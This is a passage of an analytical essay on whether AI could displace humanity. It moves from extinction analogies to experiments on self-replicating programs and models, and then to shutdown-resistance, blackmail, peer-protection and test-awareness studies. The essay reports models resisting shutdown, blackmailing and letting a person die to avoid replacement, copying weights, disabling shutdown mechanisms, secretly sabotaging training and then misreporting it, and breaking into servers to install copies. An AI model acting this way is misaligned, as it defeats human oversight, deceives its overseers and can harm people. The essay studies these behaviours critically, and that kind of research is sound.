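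*The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* (2020) counts at least 351 mammal species that have died out in the last 126,000 years, only 80 of them after 1500. The earlier extinctions included mammoths and giant ground sloths, and researchers still argue about how much hunting and changes in climate each contributed.

Hunting can wipe out a slow-breeding animal even if hunters kill only a small share of the population each year. Suppose, for illustration, that a herd of 100,000 would normally grow by 2 percent a year, and that hunters kill 4 percent. The herd then shrinks by 2 percent a year and halves about every 34 years. After roughly 535 years, about two animals are left. Hunters can therefore cause an extinction that none of them intended and most of them did not live to see.

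Boudry attributes the loss of the large mammals to human intelligence and technology, but diet probably mattered as well. A predator that lives on one kind of animal starves when that animal becomes rare, which gives the prey a chance to recover. Human hunters could live on deer, fish and plants and still kill any mammoth they met, so becoming rare did not protect the mammoths in this way. The hunters mainly treated the mammoths as food, although Boudry calls this a competition.

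Neanderthals were much closer to being rivals. They had brains about as large as ours, made tools and hunted big animals. Yet when Bostrom asked why they did not flick "the off switch to humanity", in a 2015 remark quoted by AI Impacts, he answered that humans are an intelligent adversary who can foresee threats. Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, thousands of years after modern humans began to spread through Europe. Competition for game may have been the cause, but researchers also point to disease, sudden changes in climate and the Neanderthals' small, inbred groups. Some Neanderthals had children with modern humans, and most people outside Africa still carry a little of their DNA.

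The extinction of the Neanderthals is the best example of one intelligent species displacing another, if competition with modern humans was the decisive cause. Even then, modern humans may have won through larger numbers and wider social networks rather than through cleverer individuals. The difference in intelligence between the two species is in doubt, so it is hard to draw a lesson about superintelligence from this case.

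### Domesticated animals

Some species multiplied because humans became powerful. *Circling the drain* (2022) gives estimates of the total weight of vertebrates, leaving out birds, amphibians, seals and sea lions, so that land mammals must make up most of it. About 11,000 years ago the total was some 300 million tons, of which humans were a tiny fraction. By 2015 it was 1,850 million tons:

| Group | Share of the total in 2015 |
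|---|---|
| Domesticated animals | 76% |
| Humans | 23% |
| Wild animals | 1% |

On these figures, the total weight of wild animals fell from nearly 300 million tons to about 19 million, though the early figure is much less certain than the modern one. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* (2023) discusses another well-known estimate, in which the weight of large land mammals, including humans and livestock, grew 4.5-fold rather than sixfold. It criticizes people who repeat that estimate for ignoring how little is known about the starting point. But wild animals' share today is very small, whatever the starting point was.

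Cattle outcompeted wild animals with help from people, who cleared land for them, fed them and killed the wolves. The wild ancestor of cattle, the aurochs, died out in 1627, while its tame descendants now number more than a billion. Being useful to humans protected the lineage, but humans control how the animals live.

That protection lasts only as long as the species is useful. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million around 1920 to about 3 million by 1960, because farmers had bought tractors and drivers had bought cars. Tractors displaced horses because the people who controlled horse breeding no longer needed so many horses, even though tractors have no evolutionary history, don't reproduce and never competed with horses for grass.

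### Rivals and powerful agents

These cases differ in whether they needed two competitors with a shared need:

| Case | What harmed the weaker side | Did it need a rivalry? |
|---|---|---|
| *Paramecium* in a bottle | The other species used up the food | Yes |
| *Partula* snails | An introduced predator ate them | No |
| Slitshells | Dams stopped the current | No |
| Large Ice Age mammals | Hunting, changes in climate, or both | No |
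| Neanderthals | Disputed | Possibly |
| Working horses | People bred fewer of them | No |

The absence of evolutionary competition between humans and AI therefore rules out only some of the ways one kind of being has displaced another. It does not rule out what happened to the slitshells, which required only an agent, evolved or not, with another use for the river and the power to stop its current with dams.

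But the dam builders had evolved, as had the humans in every other case. People wanted electricity for light and warmth, and each generation had children who wanted the same, so evolved drives helped to create the demand for the dams. Not every mass extinction required such drives, since an asteroid killed most of the dinosaurs, but an asteroid has no goals and cannot plan. History has no example of an agent that could dam a river but lacked evolved drives, so there is no historical evidence of how many rivers such an agent would want to dam.

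## Experiments on evolving and self-copying programs

In computer experiments since about 1990, programs have had to compete for their existence, and selfish ones evolved. More recently, researchers have found that language models can launch working copies of themselves on other machines, which bears on the persistence premise. Nobody has yet shown a capable AI system that both copies itself freely and evolves.

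### Tierra and Avida

In 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray put a single 80-instruction program into Tierra, a simulated computer he had built. The program did nothing except copy itself into free memory. Tierra gave every program turns on the processor and introduced occasional random errors into the code. When the memory filled up, a routine called the reaper deleted programs, mostly the oldest first. Ray did not score the programs or choose which ones would reproduce. A program left many descendants only if it copied itself quickly and lasted long enough to do so.

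Parasites soon appeared, although nobody had written one. Programs in Tierra find their own beginning and end by searching for short patterns in the code. A single error could turn a pattern in the middle of the original program into a match for the one at the end. The program then measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only those, leaving out the instructions for copying. But Tierra allows a program to run its neighbour's code, so the short program used a full-length neighbour's copying instructions. It multiplied faster because it had less to copy.

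Some hosts then evolved resistance to the parasites. Hyperparasites also evolved. When a parasite tried to use their code, they captured its processor time and used it to copy themselves. Boudry also mentions deception and arms races among the results. These programs had no intelligence and no human text to imitate, so Tierra is good evidence that blind selection alone can produce exploitation. Tierra is an ecosystem scenario, but a sealed one, because real processors cannot run its instructions and its programs could not spread to other computers.

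Avida followed a few years later. Each program in Avida has its own protected memory, and new copies replace their neighbours on a grid. Researchers can give extra processor time to programs that carry out logical operations on numbers. In a 2003 experiment, 23 of 50 populations evolved the hardest operation when researchers also rewarded simpler ones. None of 50 populations evolved it when researchers rewarded only that operation. Avida lies between the two scenarios because the programs copy themselves and nobody picks the parents, but people set part of the selection criterion whenever they reward a task.

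### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Müller and colleagues described as edging towards an ecosystem scenario, evolves coding agents. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started it with one agent, made of a language model and some simple software for editing files and running commands. Only the software evolves, and the model's weights stay fixed. Each round has five steps:

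1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. High scores and few working offspring improve an agent's chance, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent analyses the logs of its own test results and proposes an improvement.
3. The parent writes the improvement into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent takes a coding test, with ten tasks at first and more if it does well.
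5. The system adds the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise the system discards it.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20 percent for the first agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which has exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Among other changes, the agents had built more precise editing tools and had begun to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the underlying model with a newer one, the first agent solved 19 percent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5 percent. An agent can therefore inherit useful traits through the software around a model, even if the model's weights stay the same.

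This is a breeder scenario, as Boudry pointed out, because people chose the tests. They also fixed the rules for picking parents and keeping offspring, and the agents could not change the tests or the rules. The system lacks Tierra's struggle for existence, because the archive keeps every working agent, whatever its score. Two ancestors of the best agent, for example, scored lower than their parents. An agent therefore gains nothing by avoiding deletion or getting rid of a rival.

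Later systems give agents more control over the process. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a successor called Hyperagents makes the self-modification procedure itself editable. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides selection by how productive a whole line of descent is. A system would no longer fit the breeder scenario if its agents could also rewrite the tests and decide how many copies to run.

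### Four claims about self-replication

Reports that AI systems "can replicate" often merge four claims:

1. A system can copy its weights to another machine and start the copy.
2. It does so when nobody has told it to.
3. Its copies can keep up their numbers although people remove them and computers cost money.
4. The copies differ, and later copies inherit the differences.

Tierra's programs did the equivalent of all four inside Ray's simulated computer. For large language models, only the ability to copy weights has strong experimental support.

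### Copying on instruction

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues tested 32 AI systems built on publicly available models. They told each system to replicate itself and gave it the login details for a second machine, which was really a separate compartment on the same server. A trial succeeded if a complete copy was running there and answered a greeting.

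Each of the 32 systems had ten trials, and 11 systems succeeded at least once. The best succeeded in seven of its ten trials. One of the successful models had about 14 billion weights, few enough to run on a mid-range personal computer. The systems had to work out the steps and install missing software by themselves, but they already had access to the second machine, and nobody tried to stop them.

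The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) separately tests the skills needed for self-copying. Its RepliBench has 20 evaluations, with tasks such as passing an identity check for a financial service or buying time on a cloud computer. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of them. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models had succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. Models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and weaker at installing themselves on a new machine and keeping their access to it.

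A system can have a high average score on separate tasks and still be unlikely to complete the whole sequence. If it succeeds at each of four independent stages 60 percent of the time, it completes all four only about 13 percent of the time. RepliBench tasks are also simplified, and AISI thought in 2025 that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

At Palisade Research, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested the whole sequence, including a break-in. They instructed each model to get into a test server through a security flaw and set up a working copy of a model there. The results from the first server were:

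| Model | Weights it copied | Success, without refusals | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 15% |
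| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% | 27% |

The rise from 6 to 81 percent within nine months measures improvement in breaking in and installing a model. The Claude and GPT models did not copy themselves, because their weights stay on their companies' servers and they would first have had to steal them. The researchers gave them the public weights of a Qwen model to install instead.

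The servers were also easy targets. Each had a single simple flaw and none of the usual defences, and the instructions named the server to attack. Some models often refused the task, which is why the last two columns differ. But anyone with a model's weights can train it not to refuse, so refusals offer little protection once the weights are public.

### Copying without an instruction

Pan and colleagues also describe a system that copied itself without being explicitly told to. They gave the system, built on the model Qwen2.5-72B, a file with a notice that an upgrade would permanently shut down the old version. They then asked it to keep the system running and preserve its ongoing processes during the upgrade. It made a complete copy of itself on another machine.

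Müller and colleagues cite this result as self-replication "without explicit prompting". The description is accurate, but the user had asked for continued operation, and copying was a way to provide it. The case shows that a model can copy itself as a means to an assigned goal, which fits Bostrom's account of instrumental goals. It is weak evidence that models have a goal of persisting when nobody asks them to, especially because it comes from one model in one invented situation.

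More systematic tests check whether agents replicate while doing an ordinary job. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes a test in which an agent manages a service on a computer cluster when demand is high or resources are short. The task never mentions replication. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) evaluated more than 20 agents under similar pressures, and Air and colleagues report that over half of the models attempted to replicate.

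An attempt of this kind is hard to interpret, because starting extra copies of an overloaded service is standard practice among human administrators. It would be more worrying if an agent kept making copies after reaching its quota, or after someone had told it not to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) mentions both among the dangers.

By late 2025, AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, even though the models' skills had improved greatly. It also warns that a perfect RepliBench score would not show that a model would attempt replication unprompted. A model may therefore have the skill to replicate itself without being inclined to, as critics of the displacement argument expect.

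### Keeping a population going

A population requires more than one copy on one machine. *SOCK* (2025), another benchmark, sensibly scores replication and persistence separately, since a copy that lasts only an hour may leave no successors.

Air and colleagues came closest to creating a population, because they let copies make further copies. When Qwen3.5-122B had to attack a second server from the first one it had taken over, it succeeded in 9 percent of the runs in which it did not refuse, and the figure for the third server was 6 percent. In a separate demonstration, a single prompt led the smaller Qwen3.6-27B to spread from a machine in Canada to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers had prepared every machine, and they stopped the chain after the third copy.

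A simple formula shows what else such copies would need. Let a be the number of attempts a copy makes per hour, q the fraction of attempts that produce another working copy, and L the number of hours before someone removes it. On average, each copy then leaves this many others:

R = a × q × L

The population grows if R, the average number of new copies each copy makes, is above 1, and shrinks if it is below 1. At one attempt per hour and a success rate of 6 percent, a copy has to last about 17 hours to replace itself. That seems easy, because Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, enough time for about 14 copies.

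But the 6 percent comes from servers that all had a flaw and the right chips. If only one in a hundred machines a copy tried were suitable, the copy would have to last about 69 days. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured q on the open internet. A real copy might also reject unsuitable machines within seconds, which would raise a. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle would probably be finding enough servers with suitable chips and a flaw the model could exploit.

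A copy could rent computers instead of breaking into them, but it would need money. The smaller Qwen models run on a single specialised chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $9,000 to $18,000 a year. To earn that, a copy would have to compete for work against companies that run stronger models and pay less for computing. It could steal the money instead, but that would attract the same attention as a break-in. Either way, it would depend on existing machines, since none of these tests involved making new hardware.

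No published experiment has tested self-copying language models against defenders for weeks or months. The 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* takes a small step toward this by adding an automated process that repeatedly shuts down an agent's services to free up resources. But a simulated cluster leaves out most of what would make survival difficult, such as paying bills and dealing with people who investigate.

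### Variation among copies

Like most computer viruses, a language model that copies itself exactly cannot evolve. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, looked for other ways a model could reproduce. In the most successful, the model outputs a short program, which serves as its genome. The program trains a new model from scratch to output the same program. A model sometimes gets a character wrong, and its descendants inherit any mistake that does not break the program.

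Hintze deliberately started with a tiny model that copied its own program exactly only about 5.5 percent of the time. In each generation, a hundred such models received equal amounts of compute, and those that needed less compute to train and copied accurately left more working offspring. After 16 generations, 92 percent of copies were exact. Two chance errors caused most of the improvement, one by making the model larger and the other by making it learn faster. This was a miniature ecosystem scenario, since working offspring were the only measure of success, although Hintze designed the first program and set the amount of compute.

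Models can also pass on their weights with small random changes. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four rates of change and gave more offspring to models that did better at a simple block-catching task. None came close to mastering it. At the highest rate, most populations died out because the changes broke the copying program faster than selection could remove the damage. Twelve others survived by disabling the line of code that made the changes, after which they copied themselves perfectly and stopped evolving. Hintze ran 80 further populations in which exact copies were given no offspring, and all 80 died out.

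These experiments used models with between about ten thousand and a million weights. Hintze also tried to reproduce a real pre-trained language model, one of the smallest available, by training a new model on its output. After about two days on a powerful chip, the new model could pass on the genome but scored only about a third as far above chance as its parent on standard tests. Making a hundred better copies would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. A model that small also could not have written the program, and the smallest model that managed to write one was 45 times larger.

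So heritable variation occurs in tiny models but is impractical, for now, in the trained weights of large ones. The Darwin Gödel Machine points to a more practical route, because an agent can inherit software, which is easy to rewrite. The same is true of the system prompts in the simulated market that Pilgrim and colleagues studied. An escaped agent could keep its weights unchanged, revise its instructions and tools, and pass the revised versions on to its copies. Each part of this process has worked in a laboratory, but no experiment has combined them without people in charge of the copying.

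### The comparison with computer viruses

Boudry expects an arms race with feral AI, based on the record of computer viruses, which he considers the closest existing parallel. A new virus may have an advantage until defenders recognise it, and some viruses change their own code to keep it. But defenders have always caught up long before every computer was infected, and in decades nothing truly catastrophic has happened. He thinks the outcome could be much worse only if one AI system improved itself so fast that nobody had time to respond, which he finds very implausible.

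Boudry accepts Müller and colleagues' answer that imperfect removal selects for systems that resist it. He agrees that feral AI systems would probably be very hard to eliminate completely, but denies that this would be a disaster.

Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, wanted to stop its programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each new mutant alone in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. This worked for a while, but then the programs began to copy themselves faster again. Although they could not understand that they were being tested, they had evolved not to copy themselves when they received the inputs used in the test. So they passed the test and multiplied quickly everywhere else.

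Resistance can only evolve in this way if the copies vary. If a thousand copies of one model are identical in every respect, a method that reliably detects one will detect them all, and removing some won't make the others harder to find. Müller and colleagues' answer therefore applies fully only to agents whose software, prompts or weights change from copy to copy. In the Palisade experiments, the copies already differed in how the agents had set them up, but nobody tested whether those differences affected survival or passed to later copies.

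Language models also differ from viruses in ways that both weaken and strengthen the argument that AI will displace humans. A typical virus is tiny and runs on almost any computer of the right type. The larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes and needs two specialised chips, so far fewer computers can run it, and transferring it is easier to notice. But most viruses improve only when a hacker has time to write a new version, while an AI agent that can find security flaws could revise its own methods between one machine and the next.

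## Experiments on self-preservation in trained models

The self-copying tests mostly measured what models can do when someone instructs them. Other experiments give a model a job, let it discover that someone is about to switch it off or replace it, and record whether it interferes. These experiments bear directly on the motive premise, but a model could interfere for any of four reasons:

- It has a drive for survival and avoids shutdown for its own sake, as an animal avoids death.
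- It treats staying on as an instrumental goal, because it can't finish the job once it is off.
- Its instructions conflict, and it misjudges which of them matters more.
- It continues a familiar story in which a threatened AI fights back.

Researchers can separate these explanations, at least partly, by changing the test:

| Explanation | Shutdown comes after the job is finished | Clear instructions put shutdown first | Training adds stories about well-behaved AI |
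|---|---|---|---|
| Drive for survival | Still resists | Resists at least sometimes | Little change |
| Instrumental goal | Complies | Complies if the instruction outweighs the job | Little change |
| Conflicting instructions | Complies | Complies | Little change |
| Familiar story | Depends on the story | Often complies, because an obedient AI is now the likelier character | Resists less |

These predictions are only tendencies. For example, a model with a weak drive to survive could still obey a firm order, and it could have learned that drive from stories.

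### Shutdown during a maths test

Palisade Research ran the best-known shutdown experiment, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) treats as the most comprehensive test so far. Thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems, running a program to fetch each new one. Partway through, a message warned them that the next request would run a script that switched them off. A model counted as resisting if it answered later problems, which required getting round the script.

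OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs. Thorstad describes these as the three most capable models in the study. That might mean resistance grows with ability, but three models, two of them from the same company, are too few to separate the effect of ability from that of training details.

Palisade then told the models to comply with shutdown requests. Resistance fell to 0 percent in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 percent of the time when told explicitly to allow shutdown even if it interrupted the task, but only 2 percent of the time when told that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

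Researchers at Google DeepMind ran a similar test, mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a stricter measure. The model complied only if its very next action was to request the next problem and so trigger the shutdown. They ran each version about 1,000 times:

| Version of the test | Compliance |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown beforehand | 7% |
| Instruction beforehand to allow a shutdown | 84% |
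| Instruction that shutdown comes before everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, plus news that a newer model will replace this one after a wipe | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the model has handed in its answers | 100% |

Much of the non-compliance in the first version was mild. The model often tried to hand in its answers early or save its work. After being told to allow the shutdown, it sometimes still renamed the script or removed the script's permission to run. In other runs it stopped requesting problems because it took this to be the way to accept shutdown, and the strict measure counted that as a failure too. The OpenAI models o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, in about 500 runs each.

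The last two rows of the table are evidence against a survival drive. An animal that has just eaten still runs from a predator, but these models let people switch them off once the task was done. When the instructions were clear, telling the models that they would be erased made no difference. Researchers could still have missed a small preference for staying on. If a model resisted at random in 0.3 percent of runs, they would have about a 5 percent chance of seeing no resistance in 1,000 runs.

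The re-test does less to distinguish an instrumental goal from conflicting instructions. Under both explanations, the model resists shutdown to finish its task and complies when told that shutdown takes priority. The instructions conflict only because the model has to stay on to carry out one of them. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train a model to have a lasting goal, leave that goal out of its instructions, and then announce a shutdown that would keep the model from achieving it. A badly worded prompt could not explain resistance in that test.

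Thorstad accepts that Palisade's results are some evidence of shutdown resistance in current models, but gives four reasons why they don't show that future models would resist shutdown when their actions would lead to catastrophe. The maths test put nobody at risk of serious harm, and the results come from a single study of a single task. Most of the persistent resistance came from Grok 4, and clearer instructions removed resistance in DeepMind's re-test.

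The point about harm seems the strongest, since a model that resists shutdown to finish a maths problem might not endanger human lives to finish it. The other two points, about Grok 4 and the re-test, are weaker. DeepMind re-tested three models but not Grok 4, the most resistant, so it is unclear whether the re-test's wording would have worked on it. A company can also run very many copies of a single model, so resistance in one popular model matters even if twelve others don't resist. And clear instructions help only where someone has foreseen the conflict. An instruction to put shutdown first doesn't settle whether an agent may keep a password or reserve extra computing time.

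Boudry goes further than Thorstad, writing in Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* that today's language models are completely indifferent to interruption and shutdown. His claim fits the runs where the job was already done, but not the runs where shutdown interrupted the job. A more defensible claim, from a comment in the Human Progress newsletter, is that models which resist in one set-up and comply in another, depending on the wording, have no aim of staying alive that persists across contexts.

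### Blackmail to avoid replacement

In the maths test the models only had to tamper with a script. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tested whether models would harm people. *Agentic Misalignment*, by the programmer Willison, quotes Anthropic's description of the first version. Claude Opus 4 had access to emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

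Anthropic's 2025 follow-up study, also called *Agentic Misalignment*, tested 16 models from several companies. The models could send emails and read sensitive data on their own (Rogelberg, 2026, *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*). Some blackmailed officials or leaked information to competitors even though their instructions explicitly forbade it. VentureBeat reports that in a version with a conflict over goals, leading models resorted to blackmail 65 to 96 percent of the time. In another scenario, a model could avoid replacement by letting a man called Kyle die. According to LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, DeepSeek-R1 let him die 94 percent of the time, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did.

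Conflicting instructions can't explain much of this, because nobody had asked the models to stay switched on and the rule against blackmail was clear. Self-preservation as an instrumental goal is a better explanation if the replacement would drop the goal the model was working towards. But a blog summary by jeybird248, in *Literature Review*, reports that the threat of replacement alone was enough to produce the behaviour, even when the model had no explicit goal. If so, protecting an assigned goal can't explain those cases, and the remaining possible explanations are a drive to survive and imitation of a familiar story.

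Boudry favours the explanation that the model was playing out a story. He points out that every detail of the set-up pointed towards blackmail, and that colleagues in the emails mourned the AI system, which they called Alex, as if it were a friend about to die. In Human Progress he cites Séb Krier of Google DeepMind, who sees such behaviour as role-play. Krier says that a model placed in a story about a rogue AI writes what a rogue AI would say, and would write romance if it were placed in a romance novel.

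The heavy staging was partly deliberate. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team, who said the purpose of the exercise was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people". The blackmail rates therefore measure what models do in a scenario built to tempt them, and are almost no evidence of how often such a temptation would arise at work.

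Krier's explanation is plausible but incomplete. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 must both have learned from many stories about rogue machines, and both received the same scenario, yet DeepSeek-R1 let Kyle die in nearly every run and Sonnet 3.7 in none. Something else in their training determined whether they continued the story that way. Hinton's view that any sufficiently intelligent agent will derive a goal of survival does not explain the difference either, unless Sonnet 3.7 was not intelligent enough to see that Kyle's death would help it.

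### Changing the stories and the training

Researchers can test the story explanation by giving a model new stories. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues did this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They began with three possible causes of the blackmail. Training for good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded something like blackmail. Other training, such as training for ability, might have produced it as a side effect. Or the safety training might have had gaps, so that in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what it had learned earlier from human text.

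Their first piece of evidence is that changing a model's name changed how often it behaved badly, which would not be expected if a drive for survival caused the behavior. They used a scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4 had an opportunity to sabotage cancer research, and changed only what the scenario called the AI. The model behaved badly much more often under a randomly chosen name than as Claude, although it still did so fairly often as Claude. Its safety training had mostly taught it how "Claude" behaves, and some of that training stopped affecting its behavior when it played another character.

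Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on invented stories about AI systems that behave admirably. The stories reduced harmful behaviour even though they weren't about blackmail. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent with a larger training set that combined such stories with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow.

This result is the best evidence for the story explanation, which could easily have failed the test. It doesn't prove that stories were the whole cause, because the new documents also taught the model what good conduct is. A model that cares more about good conduct might refuse to blackmail anyone even if it still had a motive to avoid being shut down. The remaining 19 percent could come from old stories that the new ones did not outweigh, or from something else.

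Kutasov and colleagues found less support for the idea that reinforcement learning had produced the behaviour. Harmful behaviour fell during reinforcement learning both in the model trained on the new documents, which kept its earlier improvement, and in a comparison model that had not been trained on them. But the type of reinforcement learning mattered. Nearly all the exercises that taught Claude 4 models to avoid harm had been ordinary chats. When the researchers added tool descriptions to these exercises and varied the instructions, harmful behaviour by agents fell substantially, even though the tools were of no use for the requests.

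These results count against reinforcement learning as the source of blackmail in one family of models. They don't settle whether training on long tasks can teach an agent to hoard resources or avoid interruption, because Anthropic's training mixed many kinds of tasks, some meant to prevent harm. In a more direct comparison, researchers would train one copy of a model only to succeed at long tasks and another only to give answers people prefer, then tell both that they will be shut down. If the first copy resisted more often, its rewards would be the likely cause, since both copies were pretrained on the same stories.

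Kutasov and colleagues also compared ways to remove the behaviour. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining temptations very similar to those in the tests. The average rate of harmful behaviour across three tests fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3 percent. A much smaller set worked equally well, even though the AI in those examples only advised people about their own dilemmas and faced no temptation itself.

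A low blackmail score does not always mean that a model will behave well in other situations. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the test, the model's blackmail rate fell nearly to zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained this way.

### Protecting other models

In April 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz reported that models also protect each other. *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes one scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, told Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server, which would have shut down another AI system. The study covered seven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. Rogelberg reports that, to preserve the other system, all seven defied such instructions, which could mean in most runs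 or in only a few. The researchers describe models that lied, disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied the other system's weights elsewhere.

This behaviour is hard to explain as a means of completing the task, because the shutdown was the task. Conflicting instructions don't explain it well either. A drive for its own survival wouldn't lead a model to protect another model, unless it treated the other as a copy of itself or expected a favour in return. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned from human text to protect others, or that they have a general aversion to harming other agents, "or perhaps something resembling AI solidarity". The aversion need not be sinister, since developers train models to be kind, and a model could extend that kindness to other software without considering its own future.

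To tell these possibilities apart, researchers could ask a model to delete different things: an AI system described as friendly, one that has harmed people, a database that someone spent years building, and the model itself. A model that protected the friendly system and the database but not itself would be showing something closer to a dislike of destruction than to solidarity among machines.

One of Boudry's reassurances is that he expects docile AI systems to hunt down any that go feral. That defence becomes weaker if docile systems hesitate to shut others down, or hide failures from the people who ask them to keep watch, whether or not they do so from a wish to survive.

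Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe a related case in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. They put models into a fictional research project whose team planned to remove an AI model's internal representations of its own states. In the story, the agent had already objected that the change would leave the model unable to say that it withdrew its consent. The project leader overruled the agent and limited its right to post messages. Gemini 3.1 Pro, as the agent, then replaced a file so that the training would run but have no effect, and reported that everything had gone well. It admitted what it had done only when the leader asked direct questions.

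Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11 of those. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once. The other ten models never hid theirs in 200 runs, although each interfered openly at least twice. The scenario cast the agent as an objector whom others had silenced, so Krier's explanation applies here too. But the same role led most models to object openly, and only Gemini regularly hid its interference.

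### Hinton and his critics

Geoffrey Hinton and the critics in Quanta Magazine disagree about a similar experiment. In a July 2025 lecture, Hinton described a chatbot that learned it would be replaced and copied itself to another server. He told the audience that "this thing really doesn't want to be shut down". Quanta looked up the transcripts from the testing organisation Apollo Research. The researchers had given the chatbot the long-term goal of spreading renewable energy and told it to achieve the goal at all costs, because nothing else mattered. The chatbot then learned from a company email that the company had given up this goal and would shut it down. The email also described how the chatbot might copy itself.

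Quanta concludes that the chatbot cared about shutdown only because a human told it to care. This is a fair objection to Hinton's lecture, which left out the prompt, but a weaker one to the argument he gave Quanta, that an agent will derive the goal of surviving from whatever goal people give it. The researchers told the chatbot to care about renewable energy, not about itself, and copying itself was a means to that end. The experiment fits Hinton's argument, although hints in the email made the goal of surviving very easy to derive from the goal the chatbot was given.

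DeepMind's re-test doesn't fit Hinton's other remark to the lecture audience, that AI systems "want to survive like we do". All three models accepted shutdown as soon as their work was finished, as they would if survival were only a means to finishing it, whereas people go on wanting to live after they finish a piece of work. Hinton's argument about derived goals therefore has some experimental support, but his comparison with humans has very little.

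Melanie Mitchell thinks people see a survival instinct in chatbots because chatbots use language. She says nobody worries that the video generator Sora will try to avoid being shut off before it finishes a video. But Sora can only produce videos, so it has no way to resist, and its passivity is weak evidence about agents that can, for example, send emails or copy files.

Quanta also argues that self-preservation can't be a subgoal if Ezequiel Di Paolo is right about what a real stake in survival requires. It infers that a truly autonomous AI would be less useful to its owner. This gives companies a commercial reason not to build one, but that reason doesn't apply to agents that pursue an assigned goal so persistently that they work around a shutdown.

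Boudry reports a different doubt from Krier, who objects that a scenario by the AI Futures Project assumes AI abilities "must arrive packaged as a unitary entity with drives of its own". The AI Futures Project replied that people in AI companies talk about models' motivations because it helps predict what models do, and that its scenario contains many AIs with different goals. Boudry thinks this doesn't answer Krier's question, which was whether each system has goals coherent enough to make it a single agent, however many systems there are.

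The shutdown tests favour Krier on this point, at least for 2025 models. A single coherent agent that wanted to stay on should not go from 7 to 100 percent compliance when someone rewrites a paragraph. A reader of Boudry's essay replies that agents already pursue goals for about an hour and will soon do so for much longer, with a more stable identity. If that happens, an agent may keep the same goal and memories through many interruptions, and self-preservation derived from that goal could last as long as the goal does.

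Di Paolo's idea suggests another kind of experiment, in which agents must obtain resources to go on existing. The simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues had this feature, but its agents didn't know the rules, so it tested selection rather than motives. To test motives, agents would have to know what keeps them running, and survival would have to conflict with their job. Suppose an agent's job is to deliver a message, and delivery uses up its last unit of energy. An agent that treats survival only as a means will deliver the message, because survival has no further use once the job is done. An agent with a drive for survival will hesitate or keep the energy. If the instructions clearly state that delivery ends the run and that the user still wants it, a refusal is unlikely to result from misunderstanding.

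### Tests that models recognise

All these experiments depend on models behaving in a test as they would outside one. The Jerusalem Post reports that models in Anthropic's 2025 study behaved more dangerously when they concluded the situation was real. Models that recognize that they are being tested would then look safer than they are.

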